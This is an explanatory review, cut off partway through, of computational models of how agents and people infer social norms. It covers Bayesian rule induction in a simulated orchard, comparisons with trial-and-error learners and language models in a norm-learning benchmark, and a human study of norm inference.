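# How computational models infer social norms: Bayesian rule induction, universalization and virtual bargaining

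## What a model of norm learning has to explain

Social norms are rules of behavior, written or unwritten, that members of a group expect one another to follow. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence build computational models of how people and artificial agents infer these rules from little evidence, and of how people judge when it is acceptable to break one.

Suppose a woman moves to a village where people live mostly on apples. The trees with the most apples stand beside the path, but on her first morning she sees three hungry people walk past them and climb a hill to trees with fewer. As far as she can tell, they gain nothing by it. The apples by the path may be sour, or there may be a rule against picking them. If there is a rule, she still has to work out whether it forbids picking on another person's land, picking near the path, or picking there before noon, since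 what she saw fits all three.

A year later she knows the rule about other people's land. Her neighbor is away, she can't reach him, and a hard frost tonight will ruin his whole crop. May she pick his apples?

Which norms exist in the village is a question of fact, so a visitor could answer it correctly even while thinking the rule foolish. Judging what norms should permit is a different task, and more observation may not help, since perhaps nobody in the village has faced this frost before. Bayesian rule induction, statistical learning from examples and trial-and-error learning of arbitrary rules are models of how norms are inferred. Virtual bargaining (imagining what the affected people would agree to) and universalization (asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same) are models of judging what norms should permit.

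The literature mostly keeps to this division. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulate agents who infer norms from what others do and then comply with them. They note that people also decide when it makes sense to follow a norm, which their agents don't do. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, ask participants who already know the rule against interfering with a neighbor's property to judge when breaking it is acceptable.

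### Norms and sanctions

People can behave alike without following a norm. If everyone in a village carries an umbrella in the rain, a newcomer without one breaks no rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), newcomers have to recognize that a norm governs a behavior, then infer the norm's content, including whom it applies to and when.

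A sanction is an act of punishment or approval directed at someone for breaking or keeping a norm, and it can be as mild as a frown. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions are evidence that a norm exists and also give people a motive to comply. An observer can easily confuse these two effects. A child who stops picking apples after a scolding may have learned the rule, or may only have learned to avoid scoldings.

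Two kinds of norm recur in the models. A prohibition forbids an effect at all times, such as ending up with apples from someone else's land. An obligation requires a goal to be reached within a set time once some condition holds. For example, when the river gets dirty, the person whose job it is to clean it must do so within the day. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that either kind can be rewritten as the other by negating the effect, so the distinction is mostly a convenience. It still matters in practice to an observer, who can see people keep a prohibition whenever they have a chance to break it, but can see them meet an obligation only after its condition arises.

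A group's normative system is the set of all the norms it follows at one time. Learning a system is much harder than learning one rule, because any subset of the candidate rules might be the group's actual system. Twenty candidate rules give 2²⁰ possible systems, a little over a million.

### Updating beliefs on evidence

Most models of norm inference use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence.

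A box holds ten dice. Nine are ordinary and the tenth is a trick die that lands on six half the time. Someone draws a die without looking and rolls a six. How likely is she to be holding the trick die?

Her *prior* is her belief before the roll, 1/10. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true: 1/2 for the trick die, 1/6 for an ordinary one. The *posterior* is her belief after the roll. Bayes' rule says

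P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

where the denominator adds up all the ways in which the evidence could have come about. Here that gives (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/6 × 9/10) = 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. This posterior is the prior for the next roll. A second six takes her to 50% and a third to 75%. If the fourth roll is anything but a six, she drops back to about 64%.

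The ratio between the likelihoods determines how much she changes her belief, so an event that is equally probable under both hypotheses teaches her nothing, however striking it looks. She can also only divide her belief among the hypotheses she started with. If the die actually favors fives, no number of rolls will lead her to that conclusion, because it wasn't one of her two hypotheses. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2010) explains how psychologists apply the same reasoning to children's learning.

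### Agents with interests of their own

Unlike dice, villagers have preferences. To use "she walked past the best apples" as evidence about a rule, an observer must estimate how likely a person would be to do that with the rule in force and without it. Those estimates require some account of what people want and how reliably they act on it.

The usual setting is a Markov game, a model of several agents who act step by step in a shared environment. At each step the world is in some state (where the apples hang, where everyone stands), and each agent chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives her own reward. An agent who plans ahead tries to maximize the sum of her future rewards, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Because each agent has her own rewards, acting "against her interest" means choosing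 an action with a lower expected total than some other action open to her.

People don't always take the best option, though, and a model in which they did would break down at the first slip. Modelers therefore turn a difference in value into a probability. For two options A and B, the logistic choice rule is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where V is the value of an option and β measures how sensitive the chooser is to value. At β = 0 she flips a coin, and at a very high β she almost always takes the better option. With β = 1, an advantage of zero gives A a 50% chance, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, of 2 gives 88% and of 4 gives 98%. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its value. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use this version.

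Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trees by the path are worth 2 units more to a villager than the trees on the hill. Without a rule, a villager passes them by only 12% of the time. If there is a rule and villagers count breaking it as a loss of 4 units, the advantage of 2 becomes a disadvantage of 2, and they pass by 88% of the time. Seeing one villager walk past therefore multiplies the newcomer's odds in favor of a rule by about 7.4. Seeing three multiplies them by about 400, provided that they decide independently. But villagers would walk past sour apples just as reliably, so seeing more of them do so can't help her tell whether there is a rule or the apples are sour. She could tell if she saw a child pick an apple, eat it happily and get told off.

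Several of the models use or depart from the game-theoretic idea of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Philosophers have used this idea to define norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes them as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations. This partly explains why a norm lasts, but not how a newcomer can tell which equilibrium a group is in.

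An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Two neighbors share an orchard. If both let the fruit ripen, each gets 3 baskets; if both strip the trees early, each gets 1. If only one strips, he gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Stripping pays better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium leaves each with a single basket. Suppose both now come to regard early stripping as a violation that costs them 2 baskets' worth of discomfort. Stripping alone is then worth 2, less than the 3 from waiting, and stripping together is worth −1, less than nothing at all. Waiting becomes the better choice in either case. A norm with enough motivation behind it has changed the equilibrium. (Nothing in this arithmetic requires the norm to be a good one. A cost of the same size could hold a useless or harmful rule in place.)

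### Rules, outcomes and agreements

None of this settles whether the woman may pick her neighbor's apples tonight. Levine and colleagues plausibly explain why such cases keep arising. Rules save people the effort of working out the best action every time, but they have to be general to do so, because a rule detailed enough to cover every circumstance would hardly ever apply twice. Any useful rule will therefore give poor answers in some cases that nobody had in mind when it took hold, and a sensible person needs a way to recognize them.

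Moral philosophy offers three kinds of answer, and psychologists have borrowed from all of them. On a rule-based view (deontology), an act is permissible if the rules and duties that govern that kind of act allow it. On the strictest version, she must leave the apples to freeze. On an outcome-based view (consequentialism), only the consequences count, so she should pick the apples because they would otherwise rot. Who ends up with them doesn't matter unless the division affects the total benefit. On an agreement-based view, which Levine and colleagues call contractualism in a broad sense, an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it or to a principle that allows it. The neighbor would surely agree to a rescue that leaves him most of his crop, but he might well not agree to her keeping everything.

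Philosophers differ over what kind of agreement counts:

- For T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that one weighs objections person by person. I can't reasonably reject a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else more, but many small complaints don't add up to outweigh one large one.
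- John Rawls puts the parties behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, they know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing of their own traits, social position or idea of a good life. They choose principles of justice for a whole society. Rawls did not design the device for deciding about a neighbor's apples.
- David Gauthier's bargainers know exactly who they are and what they own, and each looks after himself. They settle where the largest concession that anyone makes, relative to his own best outcome, is as small as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* adds that Gauthier gave up the bargaining framework in 2013, though not the idea of rational cooperation for mutual gain.

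For a psychologist, these are different hypotheses about how people reason. If people reason like Gauthier's bargainers, they should care what this particular neighbor wants and how strong his bargaining position is, whereas if they reason as though behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who he is should make no difference.

Outcome-based and agreement-based reasoning both let her pick the apples when there is a frost, so that case doesn't distinguish them. They can differ if there is no frost, the neighbor is at home and needs his apples for the winter, and thirty families would each enjoy a few of them. Someone who adds up benefits might conclude that she may take them. The neighbor would refuse, and on Scanlon's view his loss only has to outweigh what any one family would gain, not the total.

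### What to ask of a model

To evaluate a model of either task, we need to know both what its makers built in before it received any evidence and how well it predicts human judgments. A model that starts with a short list of rules that includes the right one will find it quickly, but that speed is little evidence of how people find rules.

The built-in part includes the list of candidate rules, the prior on each, and the assumptions about how people choose. For a model of judgment, it also includes the list of people whose interests count and some measure of what they stand to gain or lose. "Built in" means in place when the modeled learning begins, which doesn't imply that humans are born with it. The woman in the village arrives with ideas about property that she picked up as a child somewhere else, and a model of her first week can start with them. Perfors (2012) argues that any learner,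 human or computer, must have a built-in space of hypotheses in the same sense in which a Bayesian model has one. So the presence of such a space can't by itself count against a model or show that anything is innate. Kemp (2007), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, holds that some of the constraints on human inference are innate and that others are almost certainly learned, and develops layered Bayesian models partly to explain how people acquire them. Whether people have an inborn capacity specific to norms is a separate dispute, and settling it requires evidence about people.

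A model's close match to people's judgments is weak evidence for it until someone has checked what rival models predict for the same cases. Levine and colleagues asked participants whether a man may damage or alter his neighbor's property when a stranger offers him money to do it. Agreement-based and outcome-based models both predict that a larger offer makes the act more acceptable, so a rise in acceptability couldn't separate them. The researchers therefore also asked how much of the money the man would owe his neighbor, a question on which the two kinds of model make different predictions.

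A model can also fit average judgments well and still be wrong about most individuals. In the same experiment, average acceptability rose with the offer and fell with the damage, as an agreement-based model predicts. But 59.7% of the participants judged every case they saw impermissible, which is the pattern of a strict rule. The smooth average trend came from a minority.

Finally, a model should predict judgments about new cases, which can be new to the participants or new to the model. Levine and colleagues chose fantastical scenarios so that participants couldn't fall back on verdicts they had already formed about familiar ones, which makes it more likely that they were working something out on the spot. Cases are new to the model when the researcher sets its parameters on one set of cases and then uses them, unchanged, to predict judgments about another. In that first experiment, the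 fitted curves came from a regression on the same judgments they describe. The theory had predicted only the direction of the two effects in advance, so the curves' close fit adds less evidence for it than it appears to.

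## Inferring a community's rules by watching its members

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulate a newcomer that watches agents who already follow a set of norms but is not told what those norms are. It learns them by Bayesian rule induction. It starts with a list of candidate rules, gives each a low probability, and then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the rule explains what the others do.

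An assumption known as shared normativity makes this manageable. The newcomer assumes that most others follow a common set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so it only has to work out which norms are in the set. It can then pool its observations of different agents. If a farmer and a cleaner both walk past the same apples, both observations are evidence for the same rule. A newcomer that explained behavior only by personal tastes would have to learn each agent's tastes separately.

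### Adding norms to a Markov game

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their formal setting a norm-augmented Markov game. It extends an ordinary Markov game with norms, beliefs about norms, and a penalty for breaking norms.

A norm here is a function that takes an agent's history (the states it has passed through and the actions it took) and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. The definition does not refer to sanctions or to anyone's reasons.

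Each agent has a prior over sets of norms, and the prior probability of a set is the product of the priors of the norms in it. In this model, believing in a norm means believing that the agents as a group will comply with it at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small allowance for lapses.

The cost C(ν) measures how much an agent minds breaking norm ν if it believes in it. The agent's reward at each step becomes

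R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(h)

where R is its ordinary reward, P(ν) is its current belief that the norm is in force, and ν(h) is 1 if its latest action broke the norm and 0 if not. In the simulation an apple is worth 1, every action costs 0.01, and breaking a prohibition costs 1. An agent that is half sure an apple is off limits values it at 1 − 0.01 − 0.5 = 0.49, and would take it. An agent that is certain values it at −0.01, and would leave it.

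Norms can be self-sustaining in such a game. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a normative equilibrium as a state in which all the agents have the same beliefs about the norms, each expects to comply at least 1 − ε of the time, and none can gain by deviating. If the agents are sure enough of a particular set of norms, a modeler can always make that set stable by setting the penalty for violations high enough.

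This definition treats belief in a norm as only a belief about behavior, so it doesn't distinguish norms from habits. If everyone in the village carries an umbrella in the rain, "carry an umbrella when it rains" counts as a norm. This will matter later, when we count the newcomer's mistakes.

### The orchard

The agents eat apples in a small grid world that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assembled from three games in Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent environments. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so an agent that strips a field bare may leave it dried out and unlikely to recover. A river slowly gets dirty, and the dirtier it is, the more slowly apples grow everywhere. Agents can clean the river, but this takes time they could have spent eating.

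Each agent has its own territory, marked only by a patch of color on the ground, so nothing physically stops other agents from walking in and eating there. Agents come in three visibly different types, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call cleaners, farmers and egalitarians, and a norm can apply to just one type.

The rules come in a small formal language based on first-order logic, which describes objects by their properties and relations. A prohibition has two parts, an action and a forbidden effect. The rule against taking other agents' apples looks like this:

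- Action: Move(m, c), meaning that agent m moves to cell c.
- Forbidden effect: Apl(c) ∧ Foreign(c), meaning that the cell holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.

Moving to the cell is allowed on its own, and so is moving to an apple at home. The agent breaks the rule only when both conditions hold where it ends up.

An obligation has a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that discharges it, and a time limit. The cleaner's duty is:

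- Precondition: Dirt(r) > 0.3 ∧ Look(m) = C, meaning that the river is more than 30% dirty and the agent looks like a cleaner.
- Postcondition: Cleaned(m, r), meaning that this agent has cleaned the river.
- Time limit: 20 steps.

A cleaner violates this duty if it does not clean the river within 20 steps after the precondition becomes true.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated their candidate rules by enumerating combinations of up to three such conditions and dropping those that could never apply or would always hold. That left 68 rules, of which 31 are prohibitions and 37 are obligations. Some are sensible, such as not picking an apple that has fewer than three others around it, but others are bizarre. One forbids agents to move while they face east, and another requires egalitarians to pay somebody whenever they haven't done so for 20 steps. These 68 candidates allow about 3 × 10²⁰ possible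 normative systems.

### Planning around the rules

An agent that knows the norms still has to decide what to do, and obligations make that hard because meeting one can take many steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan handle this by giving the agent two modes. It is usually in a reward mode, where it seeks apples, takes the penalties for breaking prohibitions into account, and ignores obligations. When an obligation's precondition becomes true, the agent switches to an obligation mode, where reaching the postcondition is worth 1 and apples are worth nothing. It then looks for the way to reach the postcondition with the lowest total penalty, including penalties for any prohibitions it would break along the way. If several obligations are triggered, it handles them in the order they arose.

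In both modes, the agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate the consequences of its actions up to 20 steps ahead. It discounts rewards by 10% for each step of delay and calculates a value for every available action.

This division keeps the computation small, but it makes the agents shortsighted about their duties. A farmer who will soon owe the cleaner a payment doesn't try to stay nearby, because it doesn't plan for the debt until the payment is due.

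The newcomer also has to act while it is still unsure of the norms. In principle it could weight each cost by its belief, as in the formula above. In the learning experiment it uses a simpler method and complies with every norm that it thinks at least 95% likely, ignoring the rest. (In the experiments on how norms pass between generations and arise from nothing, agents draw a set of norms at random from their beliefs, follow it for a while and then draw again.)

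### Learning from what others do

The newcomer sees the whole map and every action. After each step it does the following for each candidate norm and each agent it is watching:

1. It plans on the agent's behalf, as if this norm were the only one in force and the agent knew it. This gives a value for each action the agent could have taken.
2. It turns the values into probabilities with the exponential choice rule described earlier, at a sensitivity of β = 1. Actions that break the norm have lower values, so they come out as less likely.
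3. It compares the probability of what the agent actually did with the norm in force and without it, and updates its belief in that norm by Bayes' rule. It leaves its beliefs about the other 67 alone.

Take the rule "do not take apples in another's territory". Every candidate started with a prior of 0.05 in the experiments. Suppose, with invented likelihoods, that an agent who comes within reach of such an apple passes it by with probability 0.9 if the rule is in force and 0.2 if it isn't. When the newcomer sees one agent pass by, its belief becomes

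(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235, or about 0.19.

A second such observation raises it to 0.52, a third to 0.83 and a fourth to 0.96. The last value is just over the threshold, so from then on the newcomer leaves these apples alone as well.

Then the agent sees somebody take one. The probability of that was 0.1 under the rule and 0.8 without it, so the agent's odds in favor of the rule fall by a factor of eight and its belief drops to 0.73. It will now pick there itself until two more agents pass by without picking and raise its belief back above the threshold. One violation lowers the odds here more than one case of compliance raises them, because a violation is so unlikely under the rule.

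At the experiment's own settings, the newcomer usually learns much less from a single step. The penalty for breaking a prohibition is 1, so if two moves are otherwise equally good, the rule raises the probability of the compliant one only from 50% to 73%. The newcomer would need 16 such observations to raise its probability that the rule exists from 0.05 to 0.95. But it has 900 actions to learn from, because three agents each act for 300 steps.

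One of the two shortcuts that make this computable is that the newcomer assumes the others already know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. But this means it can't recognize ignorance. If another stranger picks a forbidden apple because nobody has told him about the rule, the newcomer counts this against the rule just as heavily as if an old resident had done it.

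The other shortcut is to update each norm separately, which statisticians call a mean-field approximation. It replaces 3 × 10²⁰ possible systems with 68 separate beliefs, but it also prevents one rule from explaining away the evidence for another. Suppose there are only two candidate rules, "no apples in another's territory" and "no apples in another's territory where fewer than three others grow around them", and both prohibit taking any of the four apples that agents passed by. Either rule would then explain the evidence equally well. A learner who considered the rules together would give each a probability of about 0.50 and think it only 2.5% likely that both were in force. The newcomer in the orchard evaluates them separately, gives each a probability of 0.96, and adopts both.

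### What the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, an egalitarian newcomer joined three experienced agents, one of each type, who followed five norms from the list with complete certainty. Two were prohibitions, against taking apples from another's territory and against picking where too few apples were left. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. No agent sanctioned another. Each run lasted 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran every condition 13 times.

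The study measured *recall*, the share of the community's norms that the newcomer came to hold with at least 95% confidence, and *precision*, the share of the norms it held that were really the community's. With five norms to learn, recall rose from 0.25 after the newcomer had watched for 75 steps to 0.83 at the end, while precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also varied how many norms the experienced agents followed. The last column below is a rough calculation from their averages.

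| Norms in force | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Imaginary norms adopted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

So precision is higher with more norms mainly because there is more to find. The newcomer picks up around ten imaginary rules regardless.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan looked through individual runs to see where these rules came from. Some were regularities of the environment. For example, the newcomer often concluded that agents must not move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaner kept the river well below that level, so nobody ever broke the rule. Presumably the newcomer also took the cleaning as evidence, since agents who believed in the rule would have had a reason to keep the river clean. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such rules "accidentally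 fulfilled prohibitions" and say that a better learner should recognize them. By their own formal definition, though, the newcomer wasn't wrong, because everyone's behavior fit the rule.

Other imaginary norms followed logically from real ones. A cleaner who must act whenever the river is more than 30% dirty must also act whenever it is more than 40% dirty. The list contains six weaker copies of the cleaner's duty and eight of the rule about other agents' territory. Because the model updates each norm separately, the copies can become more probable along with the originals. These errors are mostly harmless, since an agent that already leaves all foreign apples alone behaves no differently if it also believes that it should leave the sparse ones alone. The precision of 0.32 therefore probably understates how well the newcomer behaved, although it's a fair measure of how well it could have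 told someone else the rules.

The only rule the newcomer clearly failed to learn was the farmer's duty to pay. After 300 steps, its average confidence in that rule was only 0.4, eight times the prior but far below the threshold. The farmer had to run after its cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty. The chase should have been evidence of the duty, since a farmer who owes nothing has no reason to follow a cleaner, but evidently it wasn't enough. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people treat many obligations as binding even though they are hard to fulfill. To do the same, the newcomer would need to distinguish farmers who tried and failed to pay from those who didn't try.

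### What the norms did for the orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also compared communities in which the three experienced agents followed all five norms with communities in which they followed none. With the norms, the group's total reward rose throughout the run and few fields dried out. Without them, reward didn't keep rising and the share of dried-out fields grew quickly.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. The prohibition on picking apples where they were sparse had little effect, perhaps because each apple saved for later meant one fewer eaten at the time.

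This is good evidence that the five norms suit the orchard, as expected, since the researchers chose them for it. It is weaker evidence about learning. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start in one condition and had none in the other, so those three could account for almost all of the difference between the conditions. Isolating what the newcomer's learning added would require a third condition in which the same three agents follow the norms and a fourth never learns them.

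### Is it really faster than trial and error?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's boldest claim is that their agents learn orders of magnitude faster than model-free methods, in 300 steps rather than millions. Model-free methods learn by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, whereas the agents in their model plan using a model of how the world and other agents behave.

The tasks being compared are quite different. For the millions of steps, they cite *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), a simulation in which 24 agents grow berries of five colors. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a color, so everyone gains if the group settles on one, but the agents have different favorites. Each agent sees only part of the map and has to discover the rules of the game for itself. Most importantly, the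 agents have to create a convention because none exists for them to learn.

The newcomer in the orchard joins a community whose norms are already in place, and it starts with a great deal:

- a list of 68 rules that includes the right ones
- a model of the environment, which the trial-and-error learners have to do without
- knowledge of what the other agents want, without which it couldn't plan on their behalf
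- a full view of everything that everyone does
- a built-in motive to comply with whatever norms it comes to believe in

Given all of this, learning the norms means picking a few items from a list. Köster and colleagues had already raised the underlying objection that Bayesian methods work only in "small worlds" where a learner can survey the possibilities in advance.

Model-free learners sometimes get built-in help too. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a public record of every punishment, a component for predicting what the group would disapprove of, and a motive to punish it. The agents had no built-in motive to comply, so the Bayesian newcomer, which has one, still has an advantage over them.

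A count of steps also leaves out how much computing each step takes. The newcomer learns from few observations but does a lot of computing on each, because it has to maintain planned values for three agents under 68 different norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge this and suggest using fast learned guesses to narrow down the candidate norms before the careful updating begins.

A fairer test would drop a trial-and-error learner into a community that already has a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing store, where six to ten agents are already active. It has an errand to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one hidden norm, deliberately chosen to be arbitrary so that nobody could know it beforehand. Some of the 50 norms forbid using a certain door or set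 a direction for walking around the room, and others require people to queue in a zigzag. When anyone breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears over them. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and then it must run errands in new situations without ever breaking it.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of a standard model-free learner from scratch, with a million steps for each norm. The two versions succeeded in only 8% and 12.7% of the test episodes. The first version completed every errand once the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, so the errands themselves were not too difficult. Trial and error seems to be a slow way to learn a norm, even one that already exists.

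The researchers also tested large language models, which work much more like the Bayesian newcomer but without a list of candidate norms. The models had to put their current guess at the norm into words and revise it as they went. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in working out the norm rather than following it. The figure for humans is 88%, but it reflects only the best performance on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one, and the average person may have done much worse.

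The language models were weak at learning from what other agents did. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any penalty, but kept that guess until it was penalized for something else. In the worked example above, three violations would have lowered the newcomer's belief from 0.96 to about 0.04.

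The language models were less prone to the mistakes that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer made. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that drew no sanctions. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, though its success fell on two of the eight. Public sanctions probably helped it tell them apart. A newcomer in the orchard doesn't have that help, because nobody there is ever punished.

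Li and colleagues didn't include a Bayesian rule learner in their comparison. Such a learner would make good use of compliant behavior, but it would first need a language that could express a zigzag queue. It's an open question whether it would still learn quickly if it had to search such a large space of rules.

### Do people infer norms this way?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their account captures how quickly and flexibly children and adults learn norms, but they collected no human data. Their evidence about people comes from other researchers' experiments, and they didn't compare the newcomer's beliefs with people's judgments.

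The closest human evidence comes from an earlier, simpler model that Zhi-Xuan worked on. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) gave 200 Americans two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal at a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table instead of returning it. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. The other story has the same structure but is about dropping paper on the street.

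Some participants estimated the model's inputs: how likely it is that a norm exists, how likely Bailey is to want to return the tray, and how likely Bailey is to return it with and without the norm. Others made the judgments the model is supposed to predict, such as how likely it is that a norm exists given that Bailey left the tray and Casey objected. Because the inputs came from separate judgments, this is a stronger test than fitting a curve to the answers.

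The predictions were close. Participants thought a norm less likely after someone ignored it and more likely again once a bystander objected, as the model implies. Tan and Ong tried three versions, which differed in how norms and desires affect what people do:

| How norms act on behavior | Correlation, trays | Correlation, littering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, and by changing what people want | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
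| Directly only | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Only by changing what people want | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |

They favor the first version, partly for its average correlation and partly because participants said that norms affect both what people want and what they do. The correlations alone don't show which version is best. The three versions rank in opposite orders in the two stories, and in the tray story a simpler model without norms did exactly as well as the first version. Each correlation also covers only eight average judgments, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few points when most are plainly high or plainly low.

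The 2024 model is closest to the second version. It subtracts a penalty from a fixed reward, so norms change what agents do but not what they want. If Tan and Ong are right about how people think, the model simplifies something that people take into account.

Their experiment also tested much less than the orchard model attempts. Participants judged whether one norm, which the researchers had spelled out, was in force, rather than having to find it among dozens of others. Both norms were also familiar, and many participants were sure of them before they had observed anyone. Tan and Ong recommended repeating the study in a setting where people would have no idea what the norms were. The human trials in *NormGym* come close to that, but Li and colleagues ran them to check that the tasks were solvable. They recorded how well people performed and what evidence people said they had used, which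 was either mostly watching others or watching others and their own violations equally. Testing the Bayesian model would require recording how people's beliefs change after each observation and comparing these changes with the model's.

### Loosening the assumptions

The two assumptions that seem most in need of relaxing are that the candidate norms form a fixed list and that everyone else knows the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest relaxing the first by having a large language model propose norms in plain English, or judge whether someone's behavior complies with one, so that candidates need not be combinations of a few hand-picked conditions. The language models in *NormGym* do propose their own rules, but their neglect of other agents' behavior shows that they are poor at the updating that the orchard newcomer does well. Training has helped only a little so far. When Li and colleagues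 trained a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge the actions of others, its success on norms it hadn't trained on rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies the same kind of rule induction to norms of medical practice and reports a problem similar to that of imaginary rules, since agents may learn norms that are useless or even irrational. It proposes changing how far beliefs move at each update, using adaptive learning rates and momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next. It keeps the assumption that norms are shared, but it is stricter than the orchard model in one respect, because its agents expect anyone who follows a norm to act on it without fail. Taken literally, this would let a single lapse rule out a norm that everyone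 otherwise follows.

Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* describes a learner that infers which norms a population believes in from what its members say instead of what they do. The learner allows for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers. A newcomer who can ask about the rules can also learn of duties that nobody has had occasion to perform. The agents in the orchard can't talk, so their newcomer has no evidence of such duties.

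## How inferred rules pass to newcomers and arise without a founder

The newcomer in the orchard learned from agents who knew the norms from the start and never left. In real communities people die or move away, so a norm lasts only if it survives among people who had to infer it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explain this survival as a loop. Agents who believe in a norm comply with it. Newcomers take that compliance as evidence of the norm, come to believe in it and comply too, which gives later newcomers the same evidence. The norm can therefore persist without anyone teaching it or remembering how it began.

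The loop can also erode a rule. In the earlier worked example, an observer's odds in favor of the rule rise by a factor of 4.5 each time an agent passes by a forbidden apple and fall by a factor of 8 each time an agent takes one. These effects balance when agents pass by about 58% of the forbidden apples they could take. Observers tend to grow more confident and comply more when the share is higher, but when it is lower they lose confidence and start taking apples themselves, which weakens the evidence further.

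### When a set of norms is stable

The normative equilibrium defined earlier is objective, meaning that all agents share the same beliefs about the norms. In a subjective equilibrium, their beliefs may differ, and each agent only has to follow the norms it believes in and expect no gain from deviating. Suppose one flatmate thinks the house rule is "no shoes indoors" and the other thinks it is "no noise after ten". Each follows the rule she believes in and has no reason to change as long as she doesn't see the other break it.

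Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call it a normative δ-equilibrium when the agents' beliefs differ by no more than a small margin δ. Agents can agree completely and still be unsure of the rules, as when flatmates both give each rule a 60% chance. A particular set of norms is stable only when the shared belief concentrates on that set.

How sure an agent must be of a rule before following it depends on the penalty for violations. At the orchard's penalty of 1, an agent that multiplies the penalty by its confidence in the rule leaves a forbidden apple only if it is more than 99% sure of the rule. At a penalty of 3, it needs to be only more than 33% sure.

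### Passing norms between generations

To test whether norms outlive the agents who hold them, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put six agents in the orchard, two in each role. Three were experienced at the start and followed the five norms from the earlier experiment. Every agent died at the end of a fixed lifespan, and a "child" with the same role and appearance took its place. Each child started with the same low priors as the earlier newcomer. The agents started at staggered ages, so one died every sixth of a lifespan.

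Every ten steps, each agent used its beliefs to sample a new set of norms to follow, so an agent that was 70% sure of a norm followed it about 70% of the time.

The prohibition on picking apples where too few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps and one died about every eight steps. Each novice could learn from five others, all subject to the same rule. Obligations did not reliably reach the next generation even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the group tended to forget the ones it had started with. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, because the newcomer they tested earlier had learned most obligations within 300 steps.

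Part of the problem was a shortage of role models. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a young cleaner could learn the cleaner's duty only by watching the other cleaner when the river was dirty enough to trigger that duty.

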